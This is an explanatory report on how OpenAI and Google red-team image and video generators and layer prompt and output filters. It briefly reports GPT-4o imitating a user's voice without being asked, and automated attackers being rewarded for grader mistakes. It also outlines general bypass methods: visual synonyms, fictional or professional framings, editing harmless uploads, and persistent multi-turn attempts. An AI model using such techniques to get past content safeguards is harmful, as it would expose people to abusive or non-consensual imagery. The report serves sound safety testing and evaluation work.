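# Pre-release red-teaming of image and video generators, and the limits of their output filters

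## What is being tested, and what stands between a prompt and a picture?

An image or video generator is a program that makes a picture or clip from a written request, called a prompt. Most current generators can also alter a photograph the user supplies. The companies that offer them publish rules that typically forbid sexual images of children, sexual images of real people made without their consent, instructions for weapons, and some violent, hateful or deceptive pictures. Red-teaming means trying to make a system produce output its rules forbid, in order to find weaknesses. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Developers red-team a generator before they release it and adjust its safeguards. They publish some of the results in a system card or model card, which describes the model's risks, tests and safeguards at release.

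Testers attack both the generator and the several checks that surround it in a commercial product. Some checks run before a picture is generated, and others inspect the finished picture. Together they form the safety stack. A forbidden picture reaches the user only if none of the checks on its path blocks it.

### The products

OpenAI introduced its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. It previewed its video generator Sora in February 2024 and released it ten months later, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app*. On 25 March 2025, OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, a general-purpose model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. It released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, Images 2.5 in September and Images 2.6 on 4 November. The newest version also makes short looping animations, which it draws as a set of frames.

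OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (8 September 2026) reported more than 3 billion images a week. Two months later, OpenAI's own count had reached about 4 billion, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). At that volume, rare failures add up. If, hypothetically, one image in a million broke the rules and still got through, users would receive 4,000 such images a week.

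Video generators have been less consistently available. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, a decision that Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed to scarce computing power and a narrower business focus. The website and app closed on 26 April, so evidence about Sora's safeguards now concerns a product the public can no longer open. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for the API, through which other companies' software used the model. Sora may return in another form. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relays a press report, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI is discussing access to the model with a film start-up.

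Many other video generators remain on sale. Google opened Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds, to all developers on 5 November 2026, according to Mediasat's *Google випустила відеогенератор Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). Kling, Runway, Luma's Ray and Google's older Veo line are also still available. Adobe offers all four in Firefly, according to Creative Bloq's *So, what are the best AI video generators*, and Runway added image models from rival firms in November, according to its *Product Updates & Changelog* (2026). The same generator can therefore be available through several products, and the checks around it may differ between them.

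### How a prompt becomes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, engineers add varying amounts of random noise to a huge number of captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to predict that noise by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the true noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, subtracting a little of the predicted noise each time until an image is left. A numerical encoding of the prompt steers each prediction towards pictures with matching captions. A video diffusion model typically removes noise from all the frames of a clip together, which helps keep objects consistent from one frame to the next. DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 are diffusion models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes this as a fundamental difference between DALL·E and GPT-4o's image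 generation.

A native multimodal model handles words and pictures in one network. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes GPT-4o as autoregressive, with the same neural network processing all inputs and outputs. "Autoregressive" means that the model produces its output piece by piece, predicting each piece from everything before it. For text, the pieces are words or parts of words. For pictures, models of this general type use numerical codes that represent parts of an image, and a decoder turns the finished sequence of codes into pixels. Because the network processes the user's words and any uploaded photograph together, it can alter the photograph, follow long instructions and put legible text into a picture. OpenAI treated these abilities as new risks when it launched the image generation feature. A user could alter a photograph in a way that harms the person in it, or produce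 a labelled diagram for a weapon.

Diffusion models are trained to predict noise accurately, and autoregressive models are trained to predict the next piece accurately. A picture that breaks a content policy can score as well on either measure as a harmless one, and neither generation procedure includes a step that checks the picture against the policy.

A developer who wants a generator's pictures checked has to add a checker. In Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that anyone can download, the checker is a separate model derived from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. It has its own documentation, CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*. The alternative is to train the system that makes the pictures. OpenAI did this with the thinking mode of Images 2.0, in which the system reasons and can search the web before it draws. According to OpenAI's *System Card*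 (2026) for that version, the company trained the mode to turn adversarial prompts (requests written to draw out forbidden content) into safe ones. In OpenAI's tests, the thinking mode produced forbidden images much less often than the ordinary mode, but often enough that the filters were still needed.

### One request through the stack

ChatGPT Images 2.5 is a good worked example because OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes its layers of checks one by one. The card doesn't cover whether the model uses diffusion, but the checks would make sense either way. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for Images 2.6, so details may differ in the newest version. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a change to it.

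The first safeguard is filtering the training data, which happens months before a user's request. OpenAI does this to cut down on personal information and to "prevent or reduce" harmful content such as sexual material involving minors. Some of this content may still get through. Even a perfect filter would leave the model able to produce harmful images, because a useful model has to learn from ordinary pictures of faces, bodies, knives and flags, and it can combine them in ways that no training picture did.

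**Refusal.** Before the request goes to the image model, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policies, and the process stops if it finds a violation. OpenAI has rebuilt this layer more than once. In March 2025, the chat model itself could decline to call the image tool. The card of April 2026 describes dedicated safety classifiers doing this job, and by September OpenAI was using language models with special-purpose safety prompts. Stopping here saves the computation needed to generate an image, but the check has to infer from the request what the picture would show.

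**Input filter.** A request that passes goes to the image system, where a safety reasoning model checks it. OpenAI trained this multimodal model to judge inputs and outputs against written content rules. It examines all the text and every image that the image tool receives, and it can block generation. OpenAI also analyses the uploaded picture and the prompt together to find malicious edits. This matters for the colleague's photograph because the portrait is innocent by itself, and the instruction might be innocent if it concerned a shop dummy.

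**Generation and output filter.** The model then makes the image, and the same safety reasoning model inspects the result before the user sees it. If it finds a violation, the user gets no picture. The output filter is especially important because it is the only check before delivery that examines the actual picture. But because the same safety model checks both the input and the output, a gap in its training could let a violation through both checks.

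**Monitoring afterwards.** OpenAI also reviews activity after generation. It describes this review most fully for biological misuse, where it combines human reviewers with reasoning models that have strong biological knowledge, uses signals from the image monitor, and sometimes suspends accounts that show a pattern of misuse. The review can affect what a user does next, but it can't recall a picture that someone has already saved.

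The finished image carries two labels. C2PA metadata is an industry-standard record of where a file came from, and SynthID is an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Both help people recognise a machine-made picture, but neither blocks any images.

Other developers arrange the layers differently. Google Cloud's documentation for Veo lets customers work out roughly where a request failed. An error message about policy means that the input tripped a filter, while receiving fewer videos than requested means that Google blocked some of the finished ones. Some of Veo's filters also vary by customer, depending on settings and Google's approval. For instance, Google rejects requests for photorealistic celebrities unless it has put the customer's project on an allowlist.

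### Classifiers, thresholds and mistakes

Much of the stack consists of classifiers, models that sort items into categories. OpenAI's free moderation model for developers is a typical example. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it takes text and images and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the filter flags an item as violating.

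Suppose that 40 pictures in a batch of 1,000 break the rules. A false positive is a harmless picture that the filter flags, and a false negative is a violating picture that it misses. Recall is the share of the 40 violating pictures that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged pictures that break the rules.

| Threshold | Pictures flagged | Violating pictures caught | False positives | False negatives | Recall | Precision |
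|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30/40 = 75% | 30/50 = 60% |
| Low | 100 | 38 | 62 | 2 | 38/40 = 95% | 38/100 = 38% |

Lowering the threshold catches eight more bad pictures and blocks 42 more good ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm. Most people would accept it to block child abuse imagery, but far fewer would accept it to block cartoon violence.

Precision also depends on how many of the pictures violate. In ordinary traffic, where (say) only 4 pictures in 1,000 do, the high-threshold filter still catches three of the four, so recall stays at 75%. But it also still flags about 2% of the harmless pictures, or roughly 21 of them, so precision drops to one in eight even though the filter hasn't changed. This is a reason to be cautious about any precision figure from a test made up largely of nasty prompts.

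OpenAI made a trade-off of this sort in 2025 with a classifier that sorts uploaded images into photorealistic child, photorealistic adult and no photorealistic person. OpenAI tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, it identified 97% of the children (its recall), and 80% of the images it labelled "child" were labelled correctly (its precision). Recall for adults was only 77.6%. Since OpenAI did not allow edits to uploaded photographs of children at launch, some young-looking adults presumably could not edit pictures of themselves.

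Measuring recall requires deciding which images are "truly violating". For Images 2.0, OpenAI used an automated grader and took the consensus of ten judgements on each image. It calculated recall for the prompt checks and the image check separately, and for both together, counting an image as caught if either layer flagged it. The combined figure is always at least as high as the better of the two, so a recall figure means little unless the reader knows whether it describes one filter or the whole stack.

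### Red-teaming, evaluation and monitoring

In red-teaming, testers may try whatever they can think of, and they change course when something looks promising. Finding a failure proves that it is possible but gives little idea of how often it would happen. If the testers find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong place.

In this report, an evaluation runs the same prompts each time and counts the outcomes. The prompts often come from red-teaming. For image generation in GPT-4o, OpenAI had outside testers probe the system using their own tactics, then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test and ran the safety stack against it. Reusing prompts makes it possible to compare systems. OpenAI could run Images 2.5 and Images 2.0 on the same prompts and test whether the difference was larger than chance would produce. But a developer can fix every failure found with a fixed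 set of prompts and still miss the ones that nobody has found. OpenAI limits its Images 2.5 findings to "a fixed adversarial test set" and the configurations it tested, and warns that the rates do not show how often such prompts occur in real use.

Monitoring after release covers real users, including patient ones and those with aims no tester imagined. It can also change the tests. OpenAI says it studied how harms appear in production and shifted its evaluations from matching images to a list of categories towards assessing the risk of real harmful output. But monitoring starts only once people are using the product, and it finds only what a person or system notices. In 2025 OpenAI conceded that users may find ways to bully a person with an image whose meaning only that person would recognise. It directed people to report such abuse through its help centre.

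## How do developers carry out the testing before release?

OpenAI has run organised rounds of red-teaming, which it calls campaigns, with outside testers since DALL·E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company plans a campaign, from choosing which harms to test for to building an automated test from the findings. Google takes many of the same steps but has a separate team run some of the tests that inform its release decision.

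### The steps of a campaign

Staff first decide what to look for, based on which abilities are new, where earlier models broke the rules, how people will probably use the product, and who might misuse it and whom they might hurt. OpenAI concentrated on areas such as science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour when testing the language model GPT-4, but was more concerned with misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people when testing DALL·E 3.

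These priorities help determine who should do the testing. In-house testers can start early and work on versions that a company won't show to outsiders for legal or commercial reasons. Outsiders may know things the company doesn't, such as a region's politics, a language or a branch of medicine. A cartoon that means nothing to an engineer in California might be an obvious ethnic slur somewhere else. OpenAI issued an open call for experts to join its Red Teaming Network. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, give Meta and Google as examples of companies with in-house teams and list Microsoft among those that use red teams.

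Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside testers make the results more trustworthy because they have fewer conflicts of interest. This is only partly true, because OpenAI still picks the testers and decides what they may use. Pendse and colleagues also note that companies encourage or require some red-teamers to keep the weaknesses they find confidential.

The company also has to choose which version of the system to hand over. Ahmad and colleagues describe four options:

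| Version given to testers | What it is good for | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | Learning early what the model can produce | Behaves differently from the product users will get |
| Model with some safeguards, such as refusals | Testing those safeguards and planning the rest | Still differs from the final product |
| Model with refusals and surrounding filters | Looking for gaps in the safety stack | May lack the monitoring and account penalties of the live product |
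| Released product | Testing everything together | The public already has it |

A campaign can use several of these because each gives the tester different information. If the finished product refuses a request, the tester learns that one check worked, but not what the model would have generated if that check had failed. Testing a model without safeguards can show that it generates harmful material, but not whether the filters would have caught it.

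Testers may use the ordinary app, which is closest to what users see, or an API, which lets them send many requests from a script. OpenAI has also built platforms that display several outputs side by side. For each finding, a tester typically saves the prompt and the output, assigns a category and a risk level, and explains the rating. OpenAI staff then compare the finding with the company's rules, and sometimes discover that no suitable rule exists. Before releasing Images 2.0, for example, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to check pictures that its staff had tried to make useful to a novice. The expert judged a few of them accurate enough to help, and OpenAI wrote a new biological safety policy for images.

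Developers then fix the weaknesses that testers find. Testers of the DALL·E systems found that "visual synonyms", words for harmless things that look like forbidden ones, got past the defences against sexual pictures. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI strengthened those defences before it deployed the system.

Finally, OpenAI turns some of the findings into an automated test that it can repeat quickly. With DALL·E 3, human testers had found gaps involving misinformation, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI gave the testers' prompts to GPT-4, which wrote many more like them. In ChatGPT, a language model wrote the requests that DALL·E 3 received, so OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether that language model refused each bad prompt or rewrote it into an acceptable one. The test was quick because it didn't require any pictures, but it measured only the language model's behaviour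 and could not detect a forbidden picture that came from an acceptable-looking prompt.

### The Sora campaign

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes the testing of the first version of Sora in unusual detail. Early in 2024, testers worked with a model that had none of the safeguards planned for the product. From September, outside testers in nine countries used the product itself and encountered several versions of its safeguards as OpenAI built them. OpenAI names 20 individual testers and one company, Scale AI, and reports that more than 15,000 generations were tested in total. Testing continued into December, and OpenAI published the card on 9 December, which left little time to fix anything that testers found in the last round.

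Sora's testers asked for sexual content, gore, self-harm, illegal activity and misinformation, using both blunt requests and adversarial prompts. They also uploaded many kinds of images and videos, including some of public figures. They then tried the editing tools, alone and in combination, which let a user lay out a clip scene by scene, re-cut it, change things in it or merge it with another clip. Testing only text prompts would have missed much of this, because a user can edit an acceptable video into an unacceptable one.

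Uploads and editing tools exposed gaps in both the input and output filters. Testers showed that users could turn harmless uploads into sexual, violent or deceptive videos, and that OpenAI needed stronger classifiers to prevent this. Text prompts with certain fictional or professional settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added more protection. Testers who kept trying also produced material they couldn't get with a single prompt.

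OpenAI used these results to retune its prompt filters, classifier thresholds and blocklists of forbidden words and phrases. After running its own tests for nudity, it also tightened moderation of uploads that showed people.

While the red team tested Sora, more than 300 artists and other early users in over 60 countries were also using it. They made more than 500,000 requests over nine months, over 30 times the number of generations that the red team tested. They wanted to make films, and some of their feedback pushed OpenAI towards looser rules. Artists asked for more freedom with certain sensitive subjects and explained how a visible watermark got in the way of their work. OpenAI decided to let paying users download videos without the visible watermark, though the files kept their C2PA metadata.

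OpenAI built its automated evaluations from both groups' prompts and from prompts that GPT-4 wrote. The GPT-4 prompts were especially useful for unintentionally racy videos, since real examples were scarce. The campaign clearly changed the product, but it's hard to tell from the card how much safer the product became, because OpenAI did not publish how many of the 15,000 generations broke its rules or how often the same attempts succeeded before and after the repairs.

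### What OpenAI changed for GPT-4o and Sora 2

For GPT-4o's image generator, in-house testers first examined what the model could do and chose the areas that needed attention. OpenAI then brought in outside testers from its network and from Scale AI, and later turned their conversations with the model into an automated test. Whole conversations suit a chatbot because a request can depend on what the user and the model said earlier. But the testers' saved messages were reactions to an earlier version of the system, so the automated test can't respond to a new refusal as a human tester would.

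OpenAI added two other sets of tests. In one, a program used the content rules to generate thousands of synthetic conversations, some with uploaded images. In the other, staff used text prompts that reflected real situations to see how the safeguards would behave in ordinary use. For every set, OpenAI measured both whether the system avoided forbidden images and whether it allowed acceptable ones. The second measurement is needed because a system that refused everything would score perfectly on the first.

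The synthetic conversations gave results similar to those from the human testers' conversations. OpenAI took this as extra evidence that its safeguards worked consistently, though both tests could have missed the same weaknesses.

For Sora 2, released in September 2025, OpenAI again used its network of outside testers and had them also test its rules on young people and likeness. It also changed how it built the automated test. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), staff sorted thousands of the testers' prompts by subject and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which tries to comply with every request. They graded the resulting videos and then ran the production filters on them, including the checks on frames, captions and audio transcripts.

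This method produces many forbidden videos on which to test the filters. A model that often refused would have produced few, so OpenAI could have said little about the filters' recall. Like other tests built on adversarial prompts, though, this one doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would see a forbidden video.

OpenAI's more recent image cards focus on automated evaluation. The card for Images 2.5 describes OpenAI's fixed set of adversarial prompts and doesn't mention recruited human testers, though people may still have tested the system.

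### How Google divides the work

Google separates the people who improve a model from some of the people who judge it. *Veo*, the company's technical report on the video generator Veo 3, describes three kinds of testing.

The model's developers run **development evaluations** while they build it. They use automated measurements to see quickly whether a change has made violations more or less common. Google uses a classifier that evaluates the caption and the video together, because a harmless caption and a harmless video can be demeaning in combination.

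A separate team runs **assurance evaluations** to provide evidence for the release decision. It shares only general findings with the developers, not its test prompts. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on its general-purpose models, explains that developers who had the prompts could end up fitting the model to the test.

Red-teaming continues throughout development. Testers look for failures that the other evaluations don't yet cover, and Google uses any new kinds they find to improve those evaluations. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) describes the testers as a mix of internal and external specialists.

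Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council then reviews the results and decides whether to release the model. Google also tests each product that contains the model. It reported that testing of Veo 3 found policy violations and that staff dealt with "specific issues" before launch, but it didn't identify them.

The arrangement has changed a little for newer models. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), on Google DeepMind's February 2026 image model, lists assurance evaluators from outside the development team. *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), on the video model that followed in May, lists human red-teamers from outside the development team, automated red-teaming and reviews before release. It doesn't list assurance evaluations separately, but Google DeepMind presents the list as incomplete.

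Holding back the test prompts is better than having the same people write the test and fix the failures. But the assurance team and the council both belong to the company that wants to release the product. Their separation protects more against developers fooling themselves than against commercial pressure on the company.

### How automated red-teaming works

Automated red-teaming uses three components in a loop. A generator, often called the attacker, writes a request. The target, the system under test, responds. A grader then scores the response on whether it breaks a rule. The attacker uses the score as a reward, so over many rounds it gets better at writing requests that lead to rule-breaking responses.

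Google describes a loop of this kind for its general-purpose models in *Gemini 2.5*. Some Gemini models act as attackers and others, some with additional training, as graders. The attackers write in ordinary language and can't inspect the target's internal workings, so they are in roughly the same position as a normal user. Google gives them written policies, topics in the news and past incidents as starting points. Experts supply some of the policies, and Gemini writes others for people to review.

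Google says the loop yields thousands of informative examples an hour for each area it tests. That is far faster than the Sora campaign, in which people tested 15,000 generations over about three months, although text is much quicker to produce and grade than video. For an image or video generator, the grader also has to interpret the picture or clip, and any error in that interpretation affects the attacker's reward.

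Automated attackers work quickly, but their attacks aren't always varied. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) acknowledges that they have often repeated known strategies or invented new ones that didn't work. The repetition makes sense if the reward depends only on success, because an attacker that has found one way in gains nothing by looking for another.

OpenAI's researchers tried to make automated attacks more varied by changing the reward. They had one model generate specific forbidden goals and trained a second model to make ChatGPT fulfil them. The second model earned rewards for producing a violation, for achieving its assigned goal, and for using an attack unlike its earlier ones. OpenAI reported attacks that were more diverse and still effective. Its example concerned forbidden advice in text, so it isn't direct evidence about images.

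Another problem is that the attacker gets rewarded for anything the grader marks as a violation, including the grader's mistakes. Such mistakes can be common. When Google staff examined the apparent violations from other automated safety tests of Gemini 2.5, they found that the great majority were either false alarms or fairly minor.

People are also better at noticing harms that nobody has written a rule for. During tests of GPT-4o's speech feature, human testers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. A grader that only checked for forbidden words would have missed this. People's advantage is a matter of degree, since Google credits its automated loop with finding new problems before release. Ahmad and colleagues favour having people find the first examples and programs produce many variations.

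### What the work does to testers

Automation also reduces the amount of disturbing material people have to look at. Content moderators mostly review what other people have made, whereas red-teamers have to imagine what an abuser would want, try to produce it, write down what came out and start again. Pendse and colleagues argue that this active role carries its own psychological risks. They cite earlier interviews and press accounts in which red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

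It's unclear how common these problems are. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that little empirical research exists on the psychological effects of red-teaming, and much of the argument relies on comparisons with other jobs. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 content moderators in which those who saw distressing material more often tended to be more distressed. They also acknowledge that participants in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positively about their red-teaming work.

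In one experiment they discuss, researchers recreated Stanley Milgram's obedience study in virtual reality, asking participants to give electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. The participants showed signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real, and the signs were stronger when they could see and hear her than when she communicated only by text. If red-teaming works similarly, testers of realistic video may have a harder time than testers of chatbots. This isn't established, since giving shocks in a laboratory differs in many ways from testing a product.

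Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, meaning that testers should know what they are agreeing to see. But Pendse and colleagues note that many red-teamers aren't full-time employees of the companies they help, so they may not have health benefits, and confidentiality can prevent them from talking about what they saw.

### Deciding what to release

After testing, a developer can usually retune the filters, limit who gets access, or leave out a feature it can't yet control, rather than release the model as it is or cancel it.

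With the first Sora, OpenAI initially let only some users upload pictures or videos of people, and it monitored them closely. For Sora 2, it began with a limited number of invited users and imposed several restrictions at launch:

- It restricted uploads of images showing a photorealistic person, and all video uploads.
- It did not support making new videos from existing ones.
- It blocked videos of real people, including public figures, except users who had agreed to the use of their likeness through a feature called cameo.

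In May 2026, Google DeepMind restricted Gemini Omni Flash's ability to change what a person says in an existing video while the company worked out how to offer the feature safely. It did not say whether a particular test result had prompted the decision.

Withholding a feature is a dependable safeguard, but it also blocks legitimate uses. A product that accepts no uploaded faces doesn't need a filter that can distinguish a harmless edit from an abusive one every time. The artists who tried Sora told OpenAI that making videos from pictures of people was a valuable creative tool, but most users couldn't do this at first.

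The documents for Sora, Sora 2, Veo 3 and Omni Flash don't give a failure rate above which the company would not have released the product. Google set launch thresholds for child safety in its Gemini 2.5 models but didn't publish the numbers in its report. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, argue that red-teaming should be combined with thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold developers responsible for the risks it reveals.

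## Which harmful outputs do they look for?

A tester can record a violation only if the company has decided what counts as one. OpenAI and Google publish usage policies, which restrict what customers may do, and narrower rules for particular generators. They use a separate set of categories in testing. For Images 2.5, OpenAI used nine: sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse, wrongdoing and "other".

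### The two companies' rules

The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, with Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). It adds rules for particular products where these are more specific. The Google column also draws on Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, Google Cloud's list of Veo filters and Search Engine Journal's summary of the 2024 policy.

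| Harm | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content; in images, erotic content generally | Sexually explicit content and NCII; Veo's filters also cover suggestive content |
| Likeness | A person's photorealistic image or voice, used without consent in ways that could confuse authenticity | A person's image used without consent; photorealistic celebrities in Veo, unless Google has approved the project |
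| Violence and gore | Terrorism and violence; photorealistic gore in some contexts | Incitement to violence; shocking violence with excessive gore |
| Hate and extremism | Hate-based violence; extremist propaganda and recruitment | Hate speech; violent extremism and terrorism |
| Self-harm | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Facilitating self-harm, including instructions for suicide and eating disorders |
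| Politics | Campaigning, lobbying, election interference and efforts to discourage participation | Misinformation about government and democratic processes |
| Fraud and other wrongdoing | Scams, impersonation, weapons, illicit goods and services | Scams, undisclosed impersonation, phishing, other illegal activities |
| Intellectual property | Attempts to infringe other people's rights | Infringement, under Google Cloud's terms; Veo also has a "third-party content" filter |

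The lists cover mostly the same dangerous subjects but differ more in how they handle exceptions. Google may allow otherwise forbidden material for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit clearly outweighs the harm, though 9to5Google noted that the company wasn't more specific. OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners case by case, and some of its image rules also depend on context. Under either company's rules, the same picture can be acceptable in one setting and forbidden in another.

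### Sexual content and real people

Explicit sexual content is probably the easiest category to test, because the image rules forbid nearly all of it. OpenAI's general usage policies don't mention consensual erotica between adults, but OpenAI aimed to block all erotic images from GPT-4o's image generator, so a tester who gets an explicit picture doesn't need to find out whether the person in it is real or gave consent.

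Suggestive pictures are harder to judge than explicit ones. When Google tested Veo 3, it assessed "over-sexualization" separately from explicit sexualization. A swimwear advertisement, a life drawing and a medical illustration may all show a lot of skin without a sexual purpose. OpenAI's published 2025 rules on erotic images don't mention art or medicine, so a tester working only from them would have to guess which images are allowed.

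NCII adds an identifiable victim. OpenAI used heightened safeguards against it in GPT-4o's image generator, and for Sora 2 OpenAI tested sexual content that used someone's likeness separately from sexual content that didn't. The hard cases are again the less explicit ones. A picture of a woman in a bikini could be an ordinary holiday photo, but making one from a colleague's work portrait could be abusive. The difference is consent, which nobody can see in the picture. (Sexual images of children are forbidden whatever the context, but the law restricts how developers can test for them.)

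Developers therefore have to take the user's word for some of this. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to edit pictures of real people without their explicit consent. Sora later let users animate photographs of friends and family after attesting that they had consent, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Users could lie about this, which is one reason OpenAI also applied stricter filters to those videos.

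OpenAI has changed its rules about non-sexual pictures of real people several times. With DALL·E, it tried to block every picture of a public figure. In March 2025 it began allowing adult public figures in GPT-4o's images, partly to allow satire, history and political speech, but let those figures opt out. It still blocked photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors. Six months later, with Sora 2, it went back to blocking public figures by default.

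Under OpenAI's newest policy, what is allowed depends on whether someone could mistake the result for the real thing. An obvious cartoon of a prime minister would presumably be allowed, while a fake photograph of her taking a bribe would not. But people can object to a picture even if nobody believes it. Sora let users who had shared their likeness turn on stricter settings that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance.

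### Violence, hate and self-harm

OpenAI generally allows violence in artistic, creative and fictional images, but tries to block photorealistic, graphic violence in certain contexts. For example, it may allow a painting of a battle but block a photorealistic image of the same wounds. Google takes a similar approach in the Gemini app. Tom's Guide's *Gemini gets new rules of behavior* describes a rule against shocking violence with excessive blood and gore, though Google takes educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses into account.

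Testers can reasonably disagree about whether violence is "excessive". OpenAI has acknowledged that it's difficult to separate harmful gore from violence with a creative, educational or documentary purpose. It chose to be more permissive in these cases with Sora than it had been with DALL·E, while taking extra care with users who might be under 18. It applied a stricter standard to Sora's public feed and removed realistic graphic violence from it. So a tester may need to know who asked for a clip and where it will appear.

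Hateful symbols are easy to recognise but hard to judge, because the same swastika could appear in a history lesson or on a recruitment poster. OpenAI allows them in critical, educational or neutral contexts, provided the image doesn't clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, argued in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that a complete ban "could erase meaningful conversations and intellectual exploration".

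Some hateful content contains no hate symbols. To show why it judges captions and videos together, Google gives the example of a caption about a pig attached to a video of a person from a marginalised group.

For self-harm, both companies focus on encouragement and instructions, so a helpline poster or a film scene about grief can still be allowed. Eating disorders are harder to judge, because a picture of a very thin person could come from a health leaflet or from a page that encourages starvation. OpenAI has additional rules for minors, including bans on promoting unhealthy dieting and on stigmatising their bodies.

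### Deception, fraud and other wrongdoing

The harm from deception often depends on what someone does with an image or video after making it. In 2024, OpenAI gave the example of a protest scene, which a film-maker might need but someone else could post as footage of a real event. The company concluded that trying to prevent every harm of this kind was "not practical nor advisable".

OpenAI tested the first Sora for a narrower category, deceptive election content showing fraudulent, unethical or illegal activity. Fake footage of officials destroying ballots would be a clear example. It also looked for visual styles and filters that could make election videos misleading. A tester can judge these from the prompt and the video, without predicting what the user will do.

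OpenAI's usage policy covers more than its test does. It prohibits using the company's tools for political campaigning, so even an accurate poster could break the rules if a campaign made it. A tester has to know whether the user is campaigning, since the same poster could be allowed from one user and prohibited from another. Google's clause, as Search Engine Journal summarises it, is about misinformation, so the tester has to know whether a claim is true.

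Fraud raises the same problem, because a realistic receipt might be a stage prop or part of a false expense claim. OpenAI can still look for signs that suggest fraud, and for Sora 2 it used classifiers to catch certain fraud-related videos of real people. It has also forbidden users to hide that they made a picture with AI.

Instructions for crime are easier to judge because the dangerous information is in the picture. OpenAI aimed to stop GPT-4o from producing images with advice about weapons, violent wrongdoing or other illicit activities such as theft. But the material from its human testers included only 25 examples in this category, compared with 364 for erotic content and 1,266 for violent, abusive or hateful images. OpenAI generated another 309 examples of illicit advice automatically.

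Harassment is at the opposite extreme. OpenAI says it's difficult to distinguish bullying from self-deprecating humour. A cruel caricature is fine if I ask for one of myself, but it might be abuse if I ask for an equally cruel one of a classmate.

### Harm that the user didn't ask for

In its report on Veo 3, Google separated deliberate attempts to get forbidden content from failures during ordinary use. One example of an ordinary request was "a video of a civil conflict". If the model responded with extreme gore instead of, say, soldiers in a street or a crowd behind a barricade, Google would count that as a failure, even though the request was innocent.

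To find these failures, testers have to make normal requests and check whether the output is more violent or sexual than the request called for. Adversarial prompts are a poor way to find them because ordinary users don't write such prompts.

Stereotypes are another failure in ordinary use. Google had Veo 3 make 16 videos for each of 140 professions, 2,240 in total, and sorted the people in them by perceived skin tone, age and gender. It also looked at age and gender together, because earlier generators had tended to make women look younger. When the prompt didn't specify race, Veo 3 appeared to favour lighter skin. Google didn't publish the proportions in its report, so outsiders can't tell how strong the skew was or compare it with another model's.

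Google used the same professions to check whether Veo followed prompts that did specify a person's demographic group. In a smaller test, staff looked for less obvious patterns and found a risk that the model would wrongly associate particular words with particular groups. Google has also tested still images for representation, according to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generator with prompts such as "a doctor", which don't specify gender or race, and ran each one 20 times. For prompts about individuals, 79% of the people shown were male, compared with 86% for DALL·E 3, and 67% were white, compared with 90%.

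The overall percentages hide how repetitive the model was. Only 46% of the prompts about individuals produced more than one gender in 20 attempts, so the other 54% produced the same gender every time. OpenAI also reported Shannon entropy, a measure of variety. If a share *p* of the people are male and the rest are female, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 if the split is even. A 79–21 split would give about 0.74, but OpenAI reported 0.27, probably because it calculated entropy for each prompt and averaged the results. If so, the model varied gender somewhat across prompts but much less among images from the same prompt.

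OpenAI also checked whether GPT-4o overcorrected for bias by changing people's race when the prompt already implied it, as with "the founding fathers". The people in its images had the expected attributes 97% of the time, up from 92% for DALL·E 3.

An output filter can't fix this kind of bias because it checks pictures one at a time. A single picture of a white male doctor breaks no rule, and the problem appears only when someone compares many pictures.

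### What movement and sound add

OpenAI made its rules for Sora stricter than its rules for still images because Sora's output is more realistic and adds movement and sound. Google warned that a video generator could exaggerate gestures and movements in ways that reinforce stereotypes. For example, a video might caricature the way a person walks even if a still portrait of them would look respectful.

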